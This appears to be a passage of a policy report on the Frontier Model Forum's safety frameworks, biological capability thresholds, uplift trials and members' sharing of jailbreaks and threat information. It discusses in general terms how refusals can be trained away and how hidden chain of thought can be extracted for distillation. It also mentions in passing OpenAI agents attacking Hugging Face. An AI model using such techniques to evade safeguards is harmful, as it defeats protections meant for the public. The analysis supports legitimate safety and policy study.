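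Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty companies (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had meanwhile signed a separate Chinese set of commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the Seoul text. According to METR, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published frameworks by December 2025. The table combines that count with the list of remaining companies in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

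| Seoul signatories, December 2025 | Had published a safety framework for frontier models | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| Other companies | Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either among the twelve.

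All six forum members kept this promise, compared with six of the fourteen other signatories. The forum should not get most of the credit, because it admits only companies that publish guidelines on risk, and Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before Seoul. Its members also include some of the world's richest companies, which can easily afford to write such a document. The forum may have helped Amazon, Meta and Microsoft write theirs, but the count is not enough to establish that.

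### The first briefs

The forum published seven issue briefs in 2024, six of them after the Seoul summit. The first, from early May, was about measuring training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe were using training compute to decide which models needed closer attention.

Two briefs appeared on 31 July. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* covers the tests that a threshold depends on. *Foundational Security Practices* describes the baseline measures companies currently use to protect their models. This description is useful to a newcomer, but it does not establish whether those measures would stop a capable thief.

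*Components of Safety Frameworks* followed on 8 November, three months before the frameworks were due. In December the forum published two classifications of safety tests. One is specific to biology and sorts tests by method and subject. The method matters because readers learn little from a claim that a model "passed its biosafety tests" unless they know whether the company used a written quiz or watched novices work in a laboratory.

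The brief on thresholds came out on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, which was too late to guide most of the frameworks due there. The annual report credits the forum with "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". This overstates the forum's part in inventing them, since companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, before the forum had a director. The forum more plausibly contributed by comparing the early frameworks and giving later authors a common structure.

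### Too few companies, too few risks, too few outsiders

The forum's narrow membership makes it look exclusive, and its members are not fully independent of one another. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. The forum can reply that its definition of a frontier model admits companies well behind the leaders. A small group also has an advantage, because companies are more likely to discuss a dangerous weakness with five known competitors than with fifty. But this justifies keeping some discussions private more than it justifies letting the same companies write guidance for the whole industry.

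Another objection is that the forum concentrates on extreme risks and neglects harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Its scope has narrowed since the 2023 announcement, which included work on climate change and cancer. Its current mission focuses on significant risks to public safety and security, especially weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Not every developer shares these priorities. At Seoul, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which is not a member, praised the industry's growing attention to disinformation, data security and bias, and said it was essential to keep considering all possible risks. The forum's founders had said in 2023 that they would look for ways to support existing bodies with a wider remit, such as the Partnership on AI. Specialising is reasonable for an organisation with $3 million a year, as long as people understand that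 its agenda doesn't cover all of AI safety.

The lack of outsiders in the forum's governance is harder to defend. In July 2023 the founders promised to set up an Advisory Board "over the coming months", and they repeated the promise in October. The forum's later description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives, and its annual report does not mention an advisory board either. The forum has outside biosafety experts in its working groups, funds independent researchers and hosted a public discussion of frameworks during the Paris summit. These people can influence what the forum writes, but none sits on the board that oversees it.

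## How a threat model becomes a capability threshold, 2024 to 2025

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but the commitments did not explain how to turn a feared disaster into a testable statement about an AI model. The Frontier Model Forum described its members' methods in four technical reports between April and August 2025. It also published several briefs on biology, so biological weapons are the easiest case to follow from start to finish.

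A company first chooses which risks to cover. It then describes who might cause the harm and how, and looks for the step at which most of these actors would fail. The threshold is the capability that would get them past that step. The company picks tests for this capability and decides which safeguards a model must have if it reaches the threshold. In practice, companies revisit their earlier decisions as they learn more from the tests.

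### Choosing which risks count

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a frontier AI framework is most useful for risks with four features. The model must add to the danger that tools such as search engines already pose. The harm must be severe and widespread, and there must be a credible way for it to happen. The harm must also be so fast or so hard to reverse that people would have little time to respond.

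Companies have not agreed on a numerical threshold for severe harm. The forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large economic damage. For comparison, the British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. An unlikely event can still be credible enough to include in a threat model, but developers have few past cases to learn from and can easily end up speculating.

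The condition about speed could exclude even a very large harm from a framework if it built up over ten years, because a company would have time to notice it and change course. The condition is a sensible way to decide which risks need a rule in advance, but it does not rank harms by importance.

### Finding the bottleneck

Analysts can build a threat model by starting with a disaster, such as the release of a biological weapon, and working out how an AI model might help someone cause it. They can also start with something a model does well and ask how a malicious person might use it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. Companies also consult specialists, study how people misused earlier technologies, and run tabletop exercises in which participants act out a crisis. The resulting scenario should specify the attacker, the tasks the attacker has to complete, and the capabilities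 and other tools that would help.

The Frontier Model Forum divides the route to a biological attack into stages, from the first idea through design, getting materials and production to release. This matters because a model that helps greatly with an easy stage may barely change the outcome.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people without scientific training want to carry out a biological attack, and that 1 percent of them try each year. That makes ten attempts a year. Without an AI model, each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a model raises the chance of success to 1 percent, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one a decade.

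The 0.1 percent can be the product of success rates at several stages. For example, half of the people who try might produce a workable plan, 20 percent of those might obtain the materials, 2 percent of those might complete the laboratory work, and half of those might release the result. Laboratory work is the bottleneck. A model that made every plan workable would only double the overall chance of success, while one that raised the laboratory success rate from 2 to 20 percent would multiply it by ten, giving the 1 percent above.

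To get a threshold from this, someone must decide how much risk is too much. Suppose a company will tolerate at most 0.05 expected attacks a year. With ten attempts a year, it reaches that limit when an attacker's overall chance of success is 0.5 percent, which happens when 10 percent of attackers who reach the laboratory complete the work. The company could therefore set its capability threshold at a model that raises a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work from 2 to 10 percent.

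The threshold moves whenever one of the other numbers changes:

| Change to the invented example | Attempts a year | Highest tolerable chance of success | Threshold for success in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 2,000 people want to attack, not 1,000 | 20 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.5% of them try each year, not 1% | 5 | 1% | 20% |
| 40% of those with a plan get materials, not 20% | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |
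| The company tolerates 0.02 attacks a year, not 0.05 | 10 | 0.2% | 4% |

The fourth row means that a model's risk depends partly on how well suppliers screen their customers. If screening got worse, more attackers would reach the laboratory, and a model that had been acceptable would become too dangerous without changing. Better screening would have the opposite effect.

A real company would struggle to estimate any of these numbers. The Frontier Model Forum lists the same inputs (how many people might attack, how likely they are to try, and how often they would succeed) and acknowledges that there is no agreed method for combining them. People who plan such attacks hide their intentions, and so few have tried that there is little past evidence to use. The unaided success rate is hard to measure even in a laboratory. If the rate were 0.1 percent, researchers would expect about one success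 among 1,000 volunteers, and the tests could use only harmless substitutes for the real materials.

The errors also multiply. If the number of attackers, the share who try and the chance of success are each three times too low, the true risk is 27 times the estimate. In the example, the true number of attacks with a model could be 2.7 a year instead of 0.1, or about 0.004 if all three figures are three times too high. A model might also lead more people to try by making the project look feasible, and a laboratory trial would not measure that increase.

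### The biological threshold the companies share

No member of the forum publishes a calculation like this as its threshold. The members describe their thresholds in words, and their wording for biology is similar. In its May 2025 brief on biosafety, the Frontier Model Forum found the same core threshold in the frameworks of all six members. It is the point at which a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

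The forum said that reaching this threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or stronger safeguards, because advice alone does not give an attacker a laboratory or dangerous materials. It found full agreement only on the importance of measuring help to people with little skill. Several members have further thresholds for help to trained scientists, who are fewer but could do more with it.

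The brief lets each company define the most important term. Every member requires the help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but these words have no agreed meaning. In the invented example, one company could call a rise from 2 to 5 percent in the laboratory significant while another waited for 20 percent, and both would be applying the shared threshold. The forum acknowledged that this makes companies hard to compare and suggested that they try to agree on a definition.

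Companies also differ on what they compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used the online resources of 2023. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft use what is available now, which for Meta and Microsoft includes other AI models. The choice of baseline can change when a company acts. Suppose two companies act when a model raises success in the laboratory eight percentage points above their baseline, and better public tutorials have raised success without the model from 2 to 6 percent. The company with a fixed baseline would still act at 10 percent, while the company that uses the current baseline would wait until 14 percent.

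A fixed baseline becomes less informative every year. Once several freely available models far exceed the tools of 2021, almost any new model will too, including one that adds nothing to what an attacker can already get. The Frontier Model Forum left open which baseline is right.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared

The table shows three companies' biological thresholds, using the versions METR reviewed in December 2025 and the baselines the Frontier Model Forum recorded. Anthropic has since replaced its version.

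| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model does | Gives "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats | "Significantly" helps them create or obtain, and deploy, such weapons | Gives uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios |
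| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Online resources of 2023 | A world without generative AI |
| Higher threshold | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and its equipment can make a threat unaided | The model substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | None |

The lower thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic describe nearly the same attacker, someone with some technical education but no special training in weapons. Anthropic added details that make its threshold easier to test. According to the forum's brief, it assumed that the attacker had funding and up to a year. The time allowed matters because an attacker with a year can recover from failed experiments that would stop one with only a month.

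Google DeepMind changed its threshold during 2025. The version of its framework that the forum quoted in May set the threshold at significant help with scientific protocols that substantially increases a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 uses additional expected harm instead. Expected harm depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, as in the invented example, so the new wording is closer to a measure of risk, though it gives no number for how much additional harm is too much.

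The companies differ more in their higher biological thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that can carry out the whole production process through connected equipment without human help. Anthropic's concerned models that could help a state's weapons programme, which already employs experts. A model could cross one threshold without crossing the other.

Risk labels are also hard to compare. Microsoft and OpenAI both rate a model as High risk if it gives meaningful help to someone with a scientific education who wants to make a known weapon. Microsoft rates a model as Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill, whereas OpenAI reserves Critical for new threats and for production without human involvement. Two models rated High by different companies may therefore not be equally dangerous.

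Outside the forum, the differences are larger. METR reviewed twelve frameworks and found that the three most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Cohere's framework instead covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. xAI and Magic, an American start-up, rely much more than the others on numerical test scores. This makes their rules easier to check, but a score is useful only to the extent that it reflects what an attacker could do.

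### Testing for the capability

Companies can often use a simple test to decide whether a new model needs further testing for a particular risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that begins by comparing the new model with an older one. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology questions than a model the company has already judged safe without special safeguards, it probably needs no further testing for biological risk.

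If the new model scores higher, the company tests whether the model can remove a bottleneck. For biology, the forum's list of abilities to check includes expert-level scientific reasoning, help obtaining materials, help fixing failed protocols, and research the model carries out by itself. If the model appears to remove every bottleneck the company knows about, the company can add safeguards as a precaution or run an uplift trial, in which novices simulate a large part of the attack using harmless substitutes.

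Each kind of test has its own weaknesses. Comparisons become uninformative once the best models all score near the top. Experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails the test could still help an attacker in a way nobody examined. An attacker could also combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at practical details, even if each had failed a test on its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) extends this concern to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. It warns that agents combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that do not appear when a company tests either one alone.

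Simulations are the most realistic tests, but companies cannot afford to run them for every model. Simulations can also make an attack look easier than it is, because the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal that a real attacker would have to supply.

A company also has to find out what a model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly on a biology test because it declines to answer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing versions with fewer refusals and giving them the tools and prompting techniques an attacker could use. Because people keep finding better techniques after a release, the Forum also suggests leaving a safety margin or treating the result as valid only for a limited time.

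Companies can't tell from a single result whether a model has reached the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to combine several kinds of evidence, but found the field too new to specify which combination is enough. The judgement can be close. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that models such as deep research, its tool for long research tasks, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats before OpenAI applied its safeguards.

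### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund helped pay for, targets the bottleneck of practical laboratory knowledge. Dozens of virologists contributed questions. SecureBio and its partners then asked virologists to answer questions matched to their specialities, with internet access. The virologists averaged about 22 percent.

In results published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent and did better than 94 percent of the virologists. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores mainly show when models overtook specialists on this test.

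The Frontier Model Forum suggests that if novices using a model still perform well below experts on the key tasks, a company can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. After o3's result, no company could use this test to make that argument about a model of similar ability. But the virologists' low average shows how unusual the questions are. They work successfully in laboratories despite getting most of the answers wrong, so a high score cannot be necessary for laboratory work. It may not be sufficient either, because the test measures what a model knows, and an attacker would also need to know what to ask and be able to carry out the answer by hand.

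### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

Researchers tested that last link in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices harmless materials and a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. The main measure was the share who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2 percent in the group with AI models and 6.6 percent in the group without.

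Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the small difference in favour of the internet is not meaningful. The low numbers also limit what the trial can rule out. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95 percent range for the models' effect, from lowering the success rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the novices' chance of success without the trial detecting it. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had advised companies to treat negative results from simulations with caution because random variation can hide a real effect.

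The researchers found hints of a benefit in the individual tasks. The group with AI models did better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect from those models. A tenfold improvement, like the one in the invented example, would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to 66 percent, which would have been obvious. The trial is weak evidence against a moderate effect, and it doesn't show what effect the much more capable models of 2026 would have.

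It also weakens the assumption that a model with a high score on a written test will help novices. Some participants may not have known which detail to describe to the model, or may have misjudged whether a step had worked. Others may have lacked practice with the equipment. A company that treats a high test score as proof of uplift will probably overestimate the present danger. But it can still reasonably add safeguards because of the score, since trials take months and it may need to decide about a release before anyone can run one.

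### What companies publish about their tests

To check a company's conclusion about biological risk, a reader needs the threat model, the test and the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, recommends publishing the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. It recommends sharing fully specified threat models and detailed methods only with trusted parties, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers, and specific weaknesses in a model only with those who can fix them or protect against them.

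When companies hide threat models from attackers, they also hide them from outside reviewers, who can read the test result but cannot check whether the test measured the right bottleneck. According to the brief, some experts suggest that companies publish more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since there is then less to hide and outsiders could check the claim.

Companies have no common way of reporting even the public part. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed that spring. Each included useful details about its chemical and biological tests that the other two left out. A company could therefore improve its report considerably by including the kinds of details its competitors already publish.

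### Safeguards and outside assessors

In a June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum grouped safeguards for models that reach a threshold into five kinds. A company can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, detect and block dangerous use, restrict who has access, or help governments and others defend themselves. The Forum's July brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), classified safeguards against biological misuse by people with legitimate access to a model.

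The forum recommends several layers of protection because any one of them can fail. Removing all biological knowledge that could be misused would also make a model much less useful for medicine. Methods that make a model "unlearn" a subject after training may be easy to reverse with a small amount of new data. Training away a model's refusals may take only a few dozen examples.

In the invented example, the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 percent. If safeguards stop half of the ten attackers each year from getting help, the expected number of attacks is 0.055, just above the company's limit of 0.05. If they stop nine of the ten, it falls to 0.019. A company that knew its tolerance could therefore work out how often its safeguards may fail. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can tell whether blocking 90 percent of attempts is enough.

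The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that outside assessors can check this work by repeating the company's tests, reviewing its reasoning, applying their own methods to look for dangers the company missed, or supplying expertise it lacks. Of these, only the assessors' own methods are likely to reveal that the company chose the wrong bottleneck. The forum admitted that few organisations can do such work well and that, without technical standards, their results are hard to compare. It leaves companies to decide when outside assessment is appropriate, and its members differ on how and why they use it.

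### How much risk is acceptable

The main objection to the companies' thresholds is that they are qualitative and not tied to a stated level of acceptable risk. A framework may commit a company to act when a model gives novices "meaningful" help, but the company decides what counts as meaningful after seeing the test results, when a delay would cost it money. OpenAI states how large a harm must be to count as severe, but it does not say what chance of such harm it would accept, whether 1 percent a year or 0.001 percent.

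Other industries do set limits on risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of aviation, where regulators specify an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. But the forum says that aviation regulators have long flight records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither, and they also have to predict how people will behave. Capabilities are easier to measure than risks, so the forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise until risk estimates improve.

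When an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction, a company could pick the inputs that gave it the answer it wanted, which is a good reason not to let a single number decide whether to release a model. The reply gives a reason companies cannot measure the risk precisely, but it does not address how much risk they are willing to impose on other people. A company could state its tolerance and publish a wide range for its estimate. If even the low end of the range exceeded the tolerance, the decision not to release would be clear. If only the high end did, the company would have to explain why it released the model anyway.

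The Frontier Model Forum accepts that companies should not decide alone how much risk to tolerate. In a June 2025 report, it argues that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires public discussion and institutions that represent the public's priorities. It does not propose what companies should do until such institutions exist, and in the meantime each company applies its own unstated tolerance.

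The law has so far let AI companies define their own risk levels. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk for each model, including at least one the model has not reached. According to the text METR reproduces, companies must define these levels by capability and may add estimates of risk.

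## How competing companies share threats and vulnerabilities, 2025 to 2026

Each company tests its own models against its own thresholds, but competitors' models often have the same weaknesses. A prompt that gets one model to answer requests it would normally refuse may work on another with little change. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about some of the dangers they find.

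### The agreement of March 2025

All six members signed. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out the terms. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
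- Threats are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. A company might share who is behind an attempt, the method, or technical traces of the attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

Findings about capabilities of concern matter most for the thresholds in the companies' frameworks. If one company found that its new model could diagnose failed virus experiments and warned the others, they would have a reason to test their own models for the same ability. But the warning would also reveal how capable an unreleased model is, so a company has more reason to keep this kind of finding to itself.

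Only members receive the shared information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving tests, strengthening safeguards, and creating synthetic training data to repair a known safety gap. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may train its own model to resist them but may not study them for ideas to improve its products. The forum built legal and technical systems to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property, and comply with antitrust law.

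Like the rest of the forum's work, the agreement leaves out harms such as bias and disinformation. The forum chose a narrow scope so that the specialists who build defences would get information they could act on.

A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the forum's full agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know whether or how the forum enforces these rules.

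### What the members have shared

Before the members signed, the forum tried out the idea with briefings on Anthropic's jailbreak research and OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. These are the most specific examples the forum has given, and both companies published the underlying work.

The forum first reported the agreement's results in its *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026. It said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity. These are prompts that could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker. For example, a medical student might ask how a virus enters human cells. Companies can learn from comparing how they want their models to answer such questions. In May the forum added that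 sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

The forum has not published any figures or described any cases from the agreement's first year. It is unclear how many jailbreaks its members have exchanged, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. It is also unclear how quickly warnings arrive, or whether the companies would have made the same improvements without them.

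Details of jailbreaks that still work have to stay secret, but the forum could publish how many items members shared, how many members contributed, how many items led to a fix and how long the fixes took without helping anyone attack a model. There is good reason to believe members use the channel, but very little evidence of how much safer it has made their models.

The Frontier Model Forum also planned an information-sharing pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May 2026 it was still working on this and on sharing with governments. Its list of publications showed no further progress update by 10 September.

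### Adversarial distillation

The best-documented case of sharing through the forum concerns adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when someone does it covertly to another company's model, usually in breach of that company's terms of use.

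The copier sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The most valuable material is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Companies usually hide the full reasoning from users, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes ways to extract some of it, such as asking the model to correct a draft argument or to explain in detail how it would grade one.

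In its 23 February brief, the forum bases its case on safety alone. It argues that the student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards, and that this is especially worrying for skills such as advanced coding. The brief does not mention lost revenue or China.

In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, Anthropic attributed 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to them. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer could also reach. To detect distillation, a company therefore has to recognise that many accounts belong together, which may be easier if its competitors have seen the same pattern.

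OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information by April. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, described an effort through the forum to detect distillation, identify those responsible and stop them. OpenAI confirmed it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. The report did not specify what data they exchanged. Its sources said sharing was still limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust rules allowed.

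The American companies have a clear commercial motive. According to one of the same anonymous sources, US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Most Chinese developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, so customers can use them cheaply. The American companies were also looking for breaches of their terms of service, which are a poor guide to danger because a student model that had learned only to write advertisements would break the terms as much as one that had learned to hack.

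Distillation is also a security concern. The forum's director argued to a House subcommittee on 4 June that it could speed up foreign rivals' progress and so strengthen hackers linked to their governments, and that criminals could use openly released copies with no safeguards to stop them (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). However, users can train the refusals out of an openly released model, so a copy would be dangerous even if it had inherited the original model's safeguards. The added danger comes mainly from the copied abilities. The American companies have not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

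Sharing information about distillation protects both the companies and the public, but the companies more reliably. The companies benefit whenever they stop someone from copying their models' abilities, while the benefit to the public depends on whether those abilities are dangerous and whether the copier could easily have got them elsewhere.

This sharing may also harm people outside the companies. Researchers have legitimate reasons to ask a model to grade answers or generate training data, and the forum acknowledges that this makes adversarial distillation hard to detect. If companies share their suspicions, an innocent researcher could lose access to several leading models at once. Customers may pay more if the companies hold back cheaper competitors.

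The case is also weak evidence that members will share information that is more awkward to disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face the same groups copying their models, so each gains from the others' warnings and loses little by giving its own. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model has less reason to warn the others, because the warning mostly helps its rivals and may invite questions about the release.

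A White House memorandum of 23 April promised to give companies more information about large-scale distillation attempts so that they could "better coordinate against such attacks" (Defense One, 2026). The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

### Sharing, reporting and response

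In its brief of 12 May 2026, the forum tried to distinguish three activities that people often confuse. Companies share information with their peers continually, ideally before anyone is harmed. They report an incident to a government authority after an event meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

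Suppose a company discovers a jailbreak that makes its model help with hacking. It can share the jailbreak with other members so that they can test their own models. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to shut down a hospital's network, the company may have to report the attack to a regulator. It would close the criminal's accounts, block the jailbreak and work with the hospital and outside specialists during the attack.

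The forum leaves incident response mainly to the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams. They may bring in contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. The brief recommends that companies prepare plans and contacts in advance, but it does not set out a procedure for members to act together or give the forum's staff an operational role. It also does not explain how a developer should work with a victim outside the forum, such as Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents attacked two months later.

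Much of the forum's advice on reporting is sensible. If the law defines an incident too broadly, serious reports will be hard to find among trivial ones, and if the definition is vague, companies will report different things. Very short deadlines can force a company to explain an event before it understands the cause. The forum also warns that a reporting requirement achieves little unless the authority has enough staff to act on the reports.

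Its advice on near misses is more debatable. The forum suggests that companies share most of these voluntarily, and that doing so should not trigger a duty to report. It is probably right that companies would otherwise share less. But regulators might then never hear about a series of near misses at the same company, even if every other member knew. Aviation encourages candour while still letting the authorities and the public learn from the results.

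### Lessons from aviation and finance

In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misread their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, issue alerts and put reports in a public database. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish people unless they involve accidents or crimes, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid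 a penalty. NASA makes a good intermediary because it neither regulates airlines nor competes with them.

Banks share threats differently, through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit they set up in 1999. It collects reports of cyberattacks and alerts its members. A bank can report an attack anonymously, and the centre's analysts can notice when several banks face the same attacker.

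| | Aviation reporting system | FS-ISAC | Forum's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Individual aviation workers | Thousands of financial institutions | Six AI companies |
| Anonymity | NASA removes identifying details | Available to members | None announced |
| Legal protection | Limits on punishment by the FAA | A 2015 law protects sharing about cyber threats | A private agreement, with uncertain cover from the 2015 law |
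| Analyst | NASA | The centre's own staff | No independent analyst announced |
| What the public sees | A searchable database | Selected reports and warnings | Guidance and general progress updates |

Anonymity would be hard to achieve in the forum because it has only six members, and a flaw in a particular model often identifies its developer. The forum could more easily copy aviation's practice of accepting reports from individuals. Its agreement is between companies, so an engineer whose employer withholds a finding has no evident way to share it through the forum.

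The legal gap is easier to close. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes it as a model for AI safety. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that existing protections may not cover attacks such as data poisoning. It recommends an AI sharing centre that would include developers, data centre operators and national security agencies, partly because the Frontier Model Forum's agreement involves no government.

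Many specialists also want something more formal than the forum's channel. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. They ranked trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents as the second most important of the security priorities they considered. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but those services are mainly testing, auditing and monitoring, so this recommendation serves their interests less directly than others in the paper do.

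Meserole told Congress that it would be faster to strengthen existing channels than to build new institutions. As the forum's director he has an interest in this answer, but he is right that companies share more with people they already trust. His argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where organisations have exchanged warnings for decades. In July 2026 the White House added another cybersecurity channel, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI developers, security companies and operators of critical infrastructure will use it to coordinate, while engineers from industry and government decide which software flaws to fix first.

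Hersman (2026) notes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI, and that much of what the government knows about hostile actors is highly classified. A company can therefore spend months testing whether its model helps attackers overcome one obstacle without learning that intelligence agencies have seen them struggle with a different one.

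## OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council and other company councils

Companies can warn each other about dangerous uses of their models, but each one decides where its own model should stop helping. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced the Frontier Risk Council to advise it on that decision, starting with cybersecurity. Almost a year later, there was no public sign of who sat on the council or whether it had met.

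### Why OpenAI wanted outside defenders

The announcement followed a jump in scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity, although the scores did not show that any model had reached it.

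OpenAI's Fouad Matin attributed the change mainly to the models' ability to work for long periods, in an interview for Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. He thought defenders "in any defended environment" would easily catch brute-force attacks that depend on this ability. Practising defenders could have told OpenAI how far to rely on that assumption. A large bank has staff watching its network all night, but a small hospital or water utility may not. If many likely targets are poorly defended, a model could do serious damage with fairly crude attacks, and OpenAI would need strong safeguards sooner.

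The council's stated job was to advise on the boundary between useful capability and misuse. Suppose a security engineer asks a model to find a flaw in her company's mail server and write working attack code, so she can convince her managers to fix the flaw. A criminal could send the same request about somebody else's server. Council members might advise OpenAI to let the model explain and repair flaws for anyone, but write attack code only for people who have proved who they are and which systems they protect.

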